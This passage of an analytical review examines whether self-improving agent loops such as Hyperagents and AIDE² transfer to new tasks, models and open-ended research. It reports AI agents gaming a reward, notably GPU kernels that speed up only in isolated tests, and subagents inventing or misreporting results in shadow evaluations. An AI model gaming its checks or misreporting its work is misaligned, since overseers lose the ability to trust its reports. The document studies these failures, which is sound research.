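The row for the task agent alone is harder to interpret. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.0 to 0.560, but with only five runs, these intervals stretch from the lowest result to the highest. The 0.560 therefore comes from a single run, in which the initial improver did almost as well as the transferred ones. The task agent in that run may have been unusually easy to adapt, as the audit's objection suggests, or the result may have been luck. Repeating the run several times with the same task agent would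 help to distinguish these explanations.

To make the split, the researchers sorted the code changes by the file they affected, but they do not explain what they did with files that both parts use. The budgets were equal only in the number of iterations. Within each iteration, an evolved improver may make more model calls than the initial one, up to a time limit. The researchers list this as a limitation and have released their logs, so others could compare the tokens each improver used without rerunning the experiment.

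### How much of the gain is learning the format?

The initial task agent scored zero on mathematics grading for the same reason as on paper review. Its prompt gave the task's data and asked for a response but didn't list the four permitted grades. In one longer run, an early rewrite added the grades and their definitions, and the agent then stopped solving the problems and started grading the solutions. The agent had been doing the wrong task, so the fault was more than a matter of punctuation.

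Almost any repair of this fault would produce some of the 0.620 gain. One evolved grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35 per cent of solutions are correct and another 35 per cent incorrect. If that is right, an agent that gave every solution full marks would score about 0.35. ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt that the benchmark's creators wrote by hand, scored 0.670 on the same test tasks. The transferred improvers therefore brought a broken agent close to the level of a good hand-written prompt. If the researchers had also scored a plain prompt that listed the four grades, it would be clearer how much of that rise came from valid answers and how much from better grading.

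The initial improver was also a weak baseline. Its program receives the location of earlier evaluation results, but the prompt printed in the paper gives the model only the location of the code and an instruction to modify any part of it. The model must find out what the agent is for and why it fails. Evolved improvers added a step that reads recent results and puts the success rate and error messages into the prompt. This change might explain much of the improver gain, and a person could have written it in a few lines.

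The customised Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to this explanation. Its hand-written instructions included a task description, a report of the results and the agent's logs, and it did far better on paper review than the original version. The researchers do not report a version customised for mathematics grading. Learning to look at results still makes an improver better, and would be useful in many domains. But an improver that does much better than one with almost no instructions may not do much better than a competent one.

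One experiment avoids the format problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, which already gives valid grades. After 200 iterations with a transferred improver, the best agent scored 0.700 on the test set, compared with 0.670 for ProofAutoGrader, a difference of three solutions out of 100. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601 and the average grading error fell from 0.178 to 0.175. The full benchmark includes tasks the loop had used during development, so it is only partly held out.

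The evolved grader did work differently from ProofAutoGrader, which tended to treat partly successful solutions as either completely right or completely wrong. It correctly identified 43 "almost" solutions, compared with ProofAutoGrader's 13, and 72 "partial" ones, compared with 47, but recognised slightly fewer of the fully correct solutions. The loop can therefore improve grading as well as format, but by much less than 0.62.

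This experiment started from a working agent but had no matching run with the initial improver, so it does not measure the improver gain. The experiment that does measure it started from an agent with a broken format. A combined experiment would give ProofAutoGrader to both the initial and the transferred improvers. At the token rates the researchers report, a 50-iteration run on mathematics grading takes about 22 million tokens, so five runs per improver would take about 220 million in total.

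### A faster start or a higher ceiling?

Zhang and colleagues froze the improver in the imp@50 experiments, but they also ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations with self-modification allowed. The system reached 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720) when it started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680) when it started from the initial agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

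An improver that starts fresh can therefore largely catch up if it is free to rewrite itself. The transferred improvers had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations while frozen, so a longer run with self-modification added almost nothing. Both results suggest that transfer speeds up early progress more than it raises the final score. The base model or the benchmark may limit that score, since even the agent built on ProofAutoGrader reached only 0.700. However, the intervals are wide, and a modest difference in final scores could have gone undetected.

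The researchers think the higher median supports the possibility that improvements compound across runs. Compounding would require the improver's gains to grow, which this experiment did not measure. To compare speed, they could choose a target score in advance, such as 0.55, and count the iterations each run needs to reach it.

The comparison should also include the tokens used to develop the improver. The researchers estimate that one 100-iteration run on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens. Based on their estimates, 50 iterations on mathematics grading would use about 22 million more, for a total of 106 million. A fresh 200-iteration run would use about 88 million, and may have reached its final level well before the end. For a single new domain, transfer might therefore save nothing. For two similar domains, transfer would use fewer tokens, about 128 million compared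 with 176 million for fresh runs. These totals ignore price differences between the models.

### Memory and performance tracking

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to two tools that hyperagents wrote for themselves, a performance tracker and a persistent memory.

The performance tracker saves each generation's score, domain and time. It can calculate a trend by taking the average of the last five scores and subtracting the average of the five before them. If the last five scores average 0.61 and the previous five average 0.58, the trend is +0.03. The tracker returns no trend if it has fewer than ten scores.

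The persistent memory stores conclusions and plans in a file that later generations can read. In one run, the improver used this file to decide what to change next. One entry recorded that generation 55 had the best paper-review accuracy, 63 per cent, but rejected too many papers. Generation 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. After generation 66 fell to 52 per cent and accepted 94 per cent of papers, the improver used the next entry to attribute the result to an overcorrection and set out stricter rules for rejection.

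The researchers did not remove either tool to test its effect. Their explanation, which they call qualitative, comes from reading the code and the memory entries. The split experiment shows that something in the improvers carried over, but not which part. Besides these two tools and the step that reads results, hyperagents wrote code that detects when one answer dominates the predictions, and instructions to make smaller changes as iterations run out.

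The memory also may not have worked as described during the transfer. The researchers reset the improver before every modification but do not say whether this cleared the memory file. If it did, the improver could not have accumulated lessons about mathematics grading, and the gain must have come from its other code or from memory entries it brought with it.

A direct test would run the transferred improvers without the memory, without the tracker, and without either. It would also give the initial improver the step that reads results. If that addition alone raised imp@50 to about 0.6, the memory and the tracker would not be needed to explain the transfer. An easier first check would list which tools each of the five transferred improvers had. All five worked with the initial task agent, so a tool that any of them lacked cannot be essential.

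### Conditions that stayed fixed

The transfer covers only one new domain, mathematics grading, which resembles paper review. In both tasks, the agent judges a technical text, chooses from a few labels and is scored against human decisions. An initial agent also fails at both because of its output format. An improver that learned on paper review to check the format first would have a large advantage in mathematics grading, but perhaps not on a task where the initial agent already gives valid answers.

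Zhang and colleagues list several limits of their study. The task sets, base models and evaluation procedures never changed, and the scores levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The robot domain has one robot and two tasks. In paper review, the score measures agreement with past decisions rather than the quality of a review, and the base model may have memorised some of those decisions because they are public. The researchers conclude that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

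In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite the otherwise fixed rule that selects parents. All five runs began with random selection, and in each the improver soon replaced it with variants of the UCB rule, the kind of bandit rule that AIDE₈₅ uses to choose drafting strategies. The median combined test score for paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection throughout and 0.532 for the researchers' hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

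## Whether improved agents and stored lessons carry over to other tasks

The improvers in *Hyperagents* still worked when Zhang and colleagues moved them to mathematics grading. Most loops aim to produce a finished agent rather than an improver, and that agent's value depends on how well it does on tasks the loop never scored. The value of the notes an agent stores also depends on whether they help with other tasks, and they may be true only of the task that produced them.

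### How far a change can travel

A change that helps on fresh data for a familiar task may not help on an unfamiliar task. The tests of AIDE² include an example of each situation.

| Distance | What differs from the selection tasks | Example from AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| New data for the same task | the data behind the score | the private data of a selection task |
| New tasks of the same kind | the particular problem | other machine-learning competitions |
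| New kind of task | the type of problem, within the same field | speeding up GPU programs |
| New domain | the field and the knowledge it needs | weather forecasting |
| New base model | the model that the harness calls | GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Gemini 3 Flash |

The first four distances are ordered roughly from near to far. A new base model is a separate kind of change, and a test can combine it with any of the others.

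Robotics researchers also distinguish between transfer that helps before training on a new task and transfer that helps during it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) defines forward transfer as performance on a new task before any training on it, and backward transfer as the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. It notes that LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark, averages success over the course of training on a new task, which is closer to measuring how much earlier experience helps later learning. The tests of AIDE² resemble LIBERO's measure because the agent makes many scored attempts at each new task, so they measure how well it searches for a solution rather than how much it knows at the start.

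### AIDE² on outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks not used in selection. The table gives mean scores with one standard error. The scores are contest performance for ALE-Bench, a percentile for MLE-Bench, average percentage improvement for FML-Bench, and gain in forecasting skill for WeatherBench 2.

| | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
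| Tasks | 10 | 22 | 18 | 1 |
| Runs per task | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Base model | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE_human | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

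The first three benchmarks contain new tasks of kinds that the selection set also included. On each, AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ by more than three times the standard error of the difference, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gains. On FML-Bench, the agents also used a new base model, whereas the loop had selected them using Gemini 3 Flash. But the standard errors don't account for the choice of tasks. For FML-Bench, for example, they come from three repeat runs on the same 18 tasks.

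AIDE₄₇, the agent at step 47, scored higher than the final agent on MLE-Bench and the weather task, but both differences were less than one standard error of the difference. The loop accepted two more rewrites after AIDE₄₇, which brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench. AIDE₄₇ already had 70 per cent of the final agent's gain on ALE-Bench and 96 per cent of its gain on FML-Bench. The selection score kept rising after step 47, but it was a poor guide to whether the agent was still improving on other tasks.

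The comparison with AIDE_human is less favourable to AIDE² than the one with AIDE₀. AIDE₈₅ led AIDE_human by only 0.014 on MLE-Bench and 0.3 points on FML-Bench, and both differences are about the size of the noise or smaller. Its lead on ALE-Bench was large, but AIDE_human scored slightly below the stripped-down AIDE₀ there, so AIDE_human was not a demanding baseline for contest problems.

AIDE_human is Weco's own agent. To show that it is a strong baseline, Srikanth and colleagues compared it on FML-Bench with six agents that the benchmark's creators had evaluated. AIDE_human scored highest, but the margins between the leading agents were small relative to the noise. The comparison also left out AdaptiveSearch, the agent introduced by the benchmark's creators. Running several agents from other developers on all four benchmarks would better show how AIDE₈₅ compares with good human engineering.

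### One weather task

The weather task is the only test of AIDE² in a new domain. The agent receives the code of a physics-based forecasting model and tries to improve its core, which simulates the atmosphere. The score compares 1- to 15-day forecasts of four quantities, including temperature and air pressure, with a reconstruction of past weather. It measures how much better these forecasts are than assuming the weather will stay the same, and the reported gain is the improvement over the original code.

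AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three of their runs. AIDE₀ and AIDE_human found a comparable solution in at most one run each. The large gap in average scores therefore reflects how often each agent found this kind of solution.

Three runs are too few to measure that frequency well. Suppose AIDE₀ succeeded in one of its three runs and AIDE₈₅ in all three. If the two agents were equally good, four successes in six runs would still include all three of AIDE₈₅'s runs one time in five. AIDE₄₇'s three successes add some evidence, but AIDE₈₅ descends from AIDE₄₇, so the two are not independent examples of what the loop produces.

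The result is still useful because the loop never worked on weather forecasting, so it could not have stored a solution to this task. The agents may have benefited from the base model's knowledge of numerical methods, but AIDE₀ had access to the same model. The most likely explanation is that the evolved agents searched more reliably, at least on this task. A test on ten problems from several sciences would show whether this holds in other domains.

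### Reward hacking on GPU kernels

Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on a new kind of AI engineering task, which was to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran on its own. The researchers then inserted the kernel into the training code of a language model or one of two image models and measured how much of the speedup remained.

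A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but lost over half of that speedup in training, or crashed there. For example, a kernel that gains 40 per cent in isolation and 10 per cent in training would count. Because the definition ignores the agent's intentions, it includes honest optimisations that turn out to work well only in the isolated test.

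The test covered 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a training program. AIDE₀ reward-hacked on 21 pairs (55 per cent), AIDE₄₇ on 15 (39 per cent) and AIDE₈₅ on 12 (32 per cent), compared with 15 (39 per cent) for AIDE_human. The fall from 21 to 12 is about twice its standard error if the pairs are independent, which they may not be. AIDE₈₅ and AIDE_human differ by only three pairs, too few to rank them.

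An agent could also lower its reward-hacking rate by speeding up fewer kernels in isolation, since a kernel that is no faster in isolation cannot count as a reward hack under this definition. Comparing the speedups inside training would show whether AIDE₈₅ wrote better kernels or just fewer that passed the 1.02 threshold. Better kernels would be an encouraging form of transfer, because the loop never scored agents on reward hacking.

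### Evolved harnesses against repeated attempts

Even when an evolved harness scores higher, simpler uses of the same compute might do as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two at matched budgets in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They tested three base models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) and averaged two runs of each experiment.

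Under every method, the agent could make five attempts at each task. In parallel sampling, the attempts are independent and the harness is fixed. In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on a summary of the one before. Harness evolution rewrites one harness for all the tasks, while harness scaling rewrites a separate harness for each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

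| | Without tests: one chosen answer | With tests: any of five attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In the left column, the agent had no tests to check its work. It chose among the five parallel answers itself, and the other methods returned their last attempt. In the right column, tests guided the later attempts and identified any success. Harness evolution came last of the four methods in both settings. All four methods had the same number of attempts, which if anything favours those that rewrite a harness, since the rewriting uses extra tokens.

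Repeated sampling requires five more attempts on every new task, whereas a harness that transfers would help without extra attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved harnesses on 45 of the tasks, used 10 others to choose the best, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after evolution. By model, the changes were +1.2 points for Opus 4.6, zero for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini.

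This is a failure to transfer even to new tasks from the same benchmark, but the result is too imprecise to exclude a modest gain. With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, a rough 95 per cent interval is ±9 points if every attempt is independent. The true interval is probably narrower because both harnesses faced the same tasks.

Several differences could explain the contrast with AIDE². The loop in this study had five rounds, while AIDE² made 99 proposals. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, which leaves little for a better harness to add. AIDE² works on problems where an agent makes many attempts and receives a score after each. Its harness controls how those attempts build on each other, so AIDE² improved something close to the sequential refinement that did well in this study.

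When Wang and colleagues tried tasks with more room for improvement, harness changes did help. One was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out. With Claude Opus 4.8 and a budget of 2,000 actions, an agent with a fixed harness averaged 43.3 on the 25 public games. An agent that could rewrite its memory averaged 59.3, and one that could also write its own skills and tools averaged 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the three averages were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. On five long simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, rewriting the harness raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

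The agent adapted its harness to each game and was scored on that same game, so these gains involve no transfer. They are evidence that an agent can usefully rewrite its harness during a task, but another experiment would have to test whether a tool from one game helps in the next.

### How the choice of tasks affects transfer

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much more transfer in *Evo-Bench*, between tasks that were similarly closely related. Their benchmark tests how well a model can improve a harness for other agents. The model being tested rewrites the harness for up to 20 rounds, using results from 160 validation tasks in web search, office work and general assistance. The final harness runs on 448 held-out tasks from the same five source benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries out the tasks in all the main experiments.

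The initial harness scored 29.7 overall. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 45.8. A combination of human-built harnesses scored 47.5. All nine models Huang and colleagues tested produced some improvement.

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from search, which rose from 11.7 to 44.5. Office work rose from 38.4 to 41.6 and general tasks from 48.4 to 59.4. The overall scores fit a weighting of 40% each for search and office work and 20% for general tasks, so search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained. The initial harness could run shell commands but had no dedicated search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for searching the web and reading pages. Such tools help with almost any search task, so their benefit transfers easily, but this is little evidence about whether a better method would also transfer.

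Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which better harnesses tend to do better. They ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and checked whether the harnesses that did well overall also did well on each task. They removed 397 tasks for which this correlation was zero or negative, then favored the tasks with the highest correlations at each level of difficulty. This selection makes it easier to compare improvers, but the gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary tasks.

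The selection may also have favoured some competitors. The 12 harnesses came from a pool produced by four models, and three of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, took the top three places on the leaderboard. Tasks that respond to these models' earlier harnesses may respond especially well to their later ones. Selecting tasks with harnesses from models outside the competition would remove this concern.

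Other systems' gains shrink on tasks less like those used in development. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that the Mendel Gödel Machine, another system that evolves coding agents, raised accuracy on its 60 development tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The resulting agent gained only 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on a multilingual SWE-bench, about a quarter to a third as much. An agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved for the same study lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

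A larger gain on the development tasks can be a warning sign of overfitting. RRSI adds restrictions to harness evolution that are meant to prevent this. Without them, the loop scored 92.8 on its development tasks, higher than any other version, but its average on unfamiliar kinds of task stayed within a point of the original harness's. In ECG-RSI, which trains a model to read heart recordings, the error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.63 to 21.33 per cent over three rounds. Over the same rounds, the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38, and results on three of them got worse in the last round.

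### Moving a harness to another base model

A harness may compensate for weaknesses of the model it was developed with, so it may not help a stronger model. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as well as Gemini 3 Flash. They raised the budget from $5 to $20 per run because the other models cost more.

AIDE₈₅ averaged higher than AIDE₀ with all three models on both ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored 1,858 ± 22, higher than the stronger Fable 5's 1,796 ± 24 with AIDE₀. The advantage was smaller on MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 with AIDE₈₅ scored within one standard error of its score with AIDE₀.

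Some of AIDE₈₅'s advantage on ALE-Bench comes from its shorter prompts, which prevent the context-window crash that 48 of AIDE₀'s runs hit at the larger budget. This fix carries over to other models, but the score does not separate its effect from that of better decisions about what to try. Comparing only the tasks on which every AIDE₀ run finished would help separate the two.

Zhang and colleagues similarly tested finished agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine in new settings. An agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat the initial agent when both ran on o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that had evolved only on Python tasks also did better than the initial agent in other programming languages. These results fit with changes such as a more precise editing tool, which can help many models and is useful in any language.

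Evo-Bench also covers several base models, but Huang and colleagues appear to have rerun the whole loop for each model instead of moving a finished harness from one to another. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B doing the tasks, the overall score rose from 13.9 to 27.9 with one improver and 29.2 with another. With GLM-5.2 doing the tasks, it rose from 38.0 to 42.7 and 48.4. The improvers can therefore write useful harnesses for more than one model, but each harness might help only the model it was written for.

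One of these harnesses, which Qwen3.7-Max rewrote for GLM-5.2, lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9 but improved search enough to raise the overall score. The drop corresponds to 17 of the 64 general tasks, more than chance variation in the tasks would easily explain. But Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so another run of the loop might have produced a harness without this problem.

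### Lessons and stored solutions

Some systems pass on a record of earlier work as well as a harness. This record can raise later scores if it contains lessons, which are claims that change later choices and remain true on other tasks. It can also raise them if it contains solutions, such as code, tuned parameters or finished answers, which a later agent can reuse without drawing any conclusions from them.

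Suppose an agent finishes a competition to predict house prices and notes that, with small datasets, the average score over several splits of the data predicts performance on the hidden test data better than the score on one split. This note is a lesson if it holds for the next small dataset and changes how the agent evaluates its models there. The code that prepares the house-price data is a stored solution. It may work on another housing dataset, but that would not show that the agent understands why it works.

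A stored claim can fail either condition. A note may be true but change no choices because nobody reads it. The memory entry in *Hyperagents* about a generation that rejected too many papers did affect the next rewrite, but it describes one agent and doesn't help with another task. It would become a lesson if it led to a broader claim that held on other tasks, such as that correcting a bias in one large step tends to overshoot.

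A lesson can also be written as code, as in AIDE₈₅'s forking rule, which is based on a claim about stalled searches. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* distinguishes loops that keep a solution or a memory item from loops that keep a modified agent. Transfer depends on the content of what is kept, because a modified agent can contain a hard-coded answer and a memory file can contain a sound general rule.

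*RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into practice environments for self-improving agents, classifies how agents use earlier records. It lists two separate behaviours that lead to improvement: testing inherited claims, and keeping and re-evaluating saved solutions. It lists acting on unverified claims among the shortcuts. Counting these behaviours in an agent's traces would help show how it uses its memory, which a score does not reveal.

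There is some evidence that stored text can help on new tasks of the same kind. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites a controlled study in which 9 of the 11 skills chosen on validation data improved test performance. But a skill can contain general advice, ready-made steps or both, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from lessons.

### Inherited research in SwarmRSI

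In one SwarmRSI experiment, some agents started new tasks with the research state from earlier tasks, while others started with an empty state and a matched budget. The agents with the inherited state did better, but according to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, that state carried components of earlier solutions into the new tasks.

The result shows that inheriting earlier work was useful, which may be all a user cares about, but not that the agents had learned anything general. Their advantage may have come from reusable code, in which case it would shrink on tasks where the code no longer fits.

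The experiment could be repeated with four groups of agents. One would inherit only the written claims, another only the solution components, a third both, and the last neither. If the claims alone produced most of the advantage, the agents would have passed on lessons. If the claims helped only when combined with the components, they might just be instructions for using the old code. Before the experiment, someone would have to remove code, parameter values and task-specific details from the claims, preferably without knowing which results to expect.

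### Proposed tests: a placebo memory and a false lesson

Even a memory that contains no solutions can raise scores for reasons unrelated to its claims. For example, a longer prompt may lead the model to plan more carefully, or a reminder of earlier failures may make it check its work. Two additional controls, which these studies have not run, could address this.

The first is a placebo memory, which has the same length, layout and confident tone as the real one but contains no claim that helps with the new task. Evaluators could take the entries from an unrelated field, and check beforehand that they are irrelevant and harmless. All agents would have the same budget and the same chance to read their memory. The value of the lesson on a task where it is true is then

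$$L = E[\text{score with the lesson}] - E[\text{score with the placebo}]$$

Here *E* is the average over repeated runs. In an invented example, the averages are 0.57 with an empty memory, 0.58 with the placebo and 0.62 with the lesson. Having something to read adds 0.01, and the lesson's claims add another 0.04.

The second control is a task on which the lesson is false. If the lesson is that combining several models improves predictions, the new task could have a strict time limit that makes a combination fail. The task description should not reveal this, but the agent should be able to discover it from its own results. An agent that treats the lesson as a claim to test would try a combination, see it fail and move on, while one that merely follows its memory would keep trying combinations.

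Evaluators would again compare the real memory with the placebo, and define the harm as

$$H = E[\text{score with the placebo}] - E[\text{score with the lesson}]$$

They would also record how much of the budget the agent spent before it dropped the lesson. If a share *p* of future tasks makes the lesson false, and both *L* and *H* are positive, then storing it pays off on average when

$$(1-p)L > pH, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{L}{L+H}$$

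With an *L* of 0.04 and an *H* of 0.10, the lesson is worth keeping only if it is false on fewer than about 29 per cent of future tasks. An agent that quickly notices a false lesson might reduce *H* to 0.01, which would raise the limit to 80 per cent. The value of a stored lesson therefore depends partly on how well the agent checks it.

Each test should cover several lessons and several tasks per lesson, because one badly chosen task could otherwise decide the result. Evaluators should also choose the tasks before seeing how the agents perform, and have someone independently check whether each lesson holds on each of its tasks. For a claim about machine learning, evaluators can often do this themselves by running both options the claim compares.

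## Research judgement that scored tasks do not measure

Every transfer test described so far gave the agent a score to raise. Even the weather task, which was in an unfamiliar field, came with code to improve and a measure of forecasting skill. Researchers often start without either, and have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when a line of research has failed.

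### What a loop can select for

Scored tasks may miss research judgement because a self-modification loop can select only for behaviour that affects its score, and most scored tasks supply both the question and the metric. A system can therefore improve on these tasks without getting better at choosing questions, planning what evidence to collect or deciding when to abandon a failing line of work.

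A loop that chooses versions by score selects, almost by definition, only for what affects the score. Conduct that isn't scored can still improve, because an improver may write a general rule that raises the score and also helps elsewhere. For example, AIDE²'s agents reward-hacked less often although the loop never scored them on reward hacking. But the loop can't detect such a side benefit, so it can't stop a later rewrite from removing it.

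Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that in most recent work on autonomous AI research, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², agents try to improve a fixed, narrow metric. Some tasks give agents more than a metric. In RExBench, agents implement 12 extensions of published AI papers, and experts have already written the hypotheses. In a contest run by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. They know the target and start from a tuned training script. They also know that a better method exists, so they never have to judge whether the search is worth the effort.

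The conclusion is weakest for abandoning a failing line of work. A search policy is arguably already a form of research judgement, and AIDE₈₅'s rule for leaving a stalled strategy is an example. Scored research also involves many failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how two leading contributors to a contest for training a language model as fast as possible told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent that recognised bad ideas sooner would get further on the same budget, so a loop could select for that skill.

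An agent's skill at deciding when to abandon an approach may depend on having a score. In a training contest, the agent can see that its last ten attempts brought no improvement. On an open question, a null result may mean that the hypothesis is false or that the experiment was too small to detect the effect. An agent that always moves on when results stall could drop good hypotheses after weak tests.

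A score also doesn't distinguish a new idea from a familiar one that works equally well. METR had six AI models work on the same contest. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but The Decoder reports that many were not very original.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) is a possible counter-example to the argument. It describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, much as a researcher would. Its developers trained it on replication tasks from 100 published papers, and the pair did better than the larger model alone. This suggests that practice on replication can improve how a system handles underspecified problems. However, a replication takes its question from the original paper, so it gives no practice in choosing one. Faraday's gain also came from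 training a model, whereas the loops discussed here mostly rewrite a harness.

Better scores might therefore come without better judgement. Finding out how often they do requires tests in which the agent has to make these decisions itself.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test of research judgement called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and tries to answer it without seeing the paper. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings because they are unpublished, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

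The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas question is whether changes to a language model's parameters can measure and control its personality traits. The TabPFN question is how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a change in the data makes the model less accurate, but not when the change is harmless.

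Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The agent had six days, including a 24-hour extension, a $3,000 budget for model API calls, and separate compute credits. It could search the web, delegate work to subagents, and check its remaining time and money at any point. It could also send drafts to a reviewing subagent and three outside AI review tools.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The agents had completed all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics, such as a harness bug. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Problems arose when the agents had to test those hypotheses and respond to the results.

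Both agents committed early. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small or artificial tests. The researchers had seen the same habit in pilot runs and added a rule against writing the paper in the first 48 hours. A subagent could overrule it by judging the exploration sufficient, and the agents still committed early. Adding an explicit rule about research method to a harness therefore may not change the agent's behaviour much.

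The agents also left most of their money unspent. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 out of $3,000. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. It reported many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The subagent's rejections may not show that it can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

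Neither agent changed its overall approach after the first day. Both repeated experiments and added checks, but they rarely used fresh subagents to start over. When its detectors failed, the TabPFN agent argued that no detector of the kind it had sought could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent may have made this claim partly because the test required a paper and gave it no way to report that it had no answer.

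The agents were honest about each experiment, but they still chose weak experiments or drew too broad a conclusion from them. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and accepted the result, even though it overturned the agent's main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in either run. They identified five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported results, and the lead agents caught all five.

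### How far the shadow evaluations reach

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach. David Africa wrote in a side comment that the Personas paper missed the point of the paper he had co-authored. One member of the core research team also co-authored the TabPFN paper, and some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers disclose these potential biases and have released the reviews, along with the run logs where confidentiality allowed.

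The harness was another possible cause of failure. A bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context at each reset. To check this, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused.

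The failures therefore do not seem specific to one model or harness, though their cause is less clear. Some of the paper's co-authors attribute them to a lack of creativity. Others suspect poor judgement or early beliefs that the agents failed to revise.

The agents in the shadow evaluations did not modify themselves, so their failures show what a self-modifying system would need to improve, but not whether self-modification would improve it. After the pilot runs, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to revise the harness to prevent the failures they had seen. The model relied heavily on a single example, changed rules throughout the harness and did not address the main problems. This was one attempt without a selection loop, so it is weak evidence about such loops. It does suggest that they could face a similar problem, since why an agent fails at research is itself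 a research question, and an improver may approach it with the same poor judgement.

How much this matters for AI progress depends on how much research lacks a usable score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, expects agents to speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but not to bring about explosive progress that way. It appeals to Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole speeds up by a factor of

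$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

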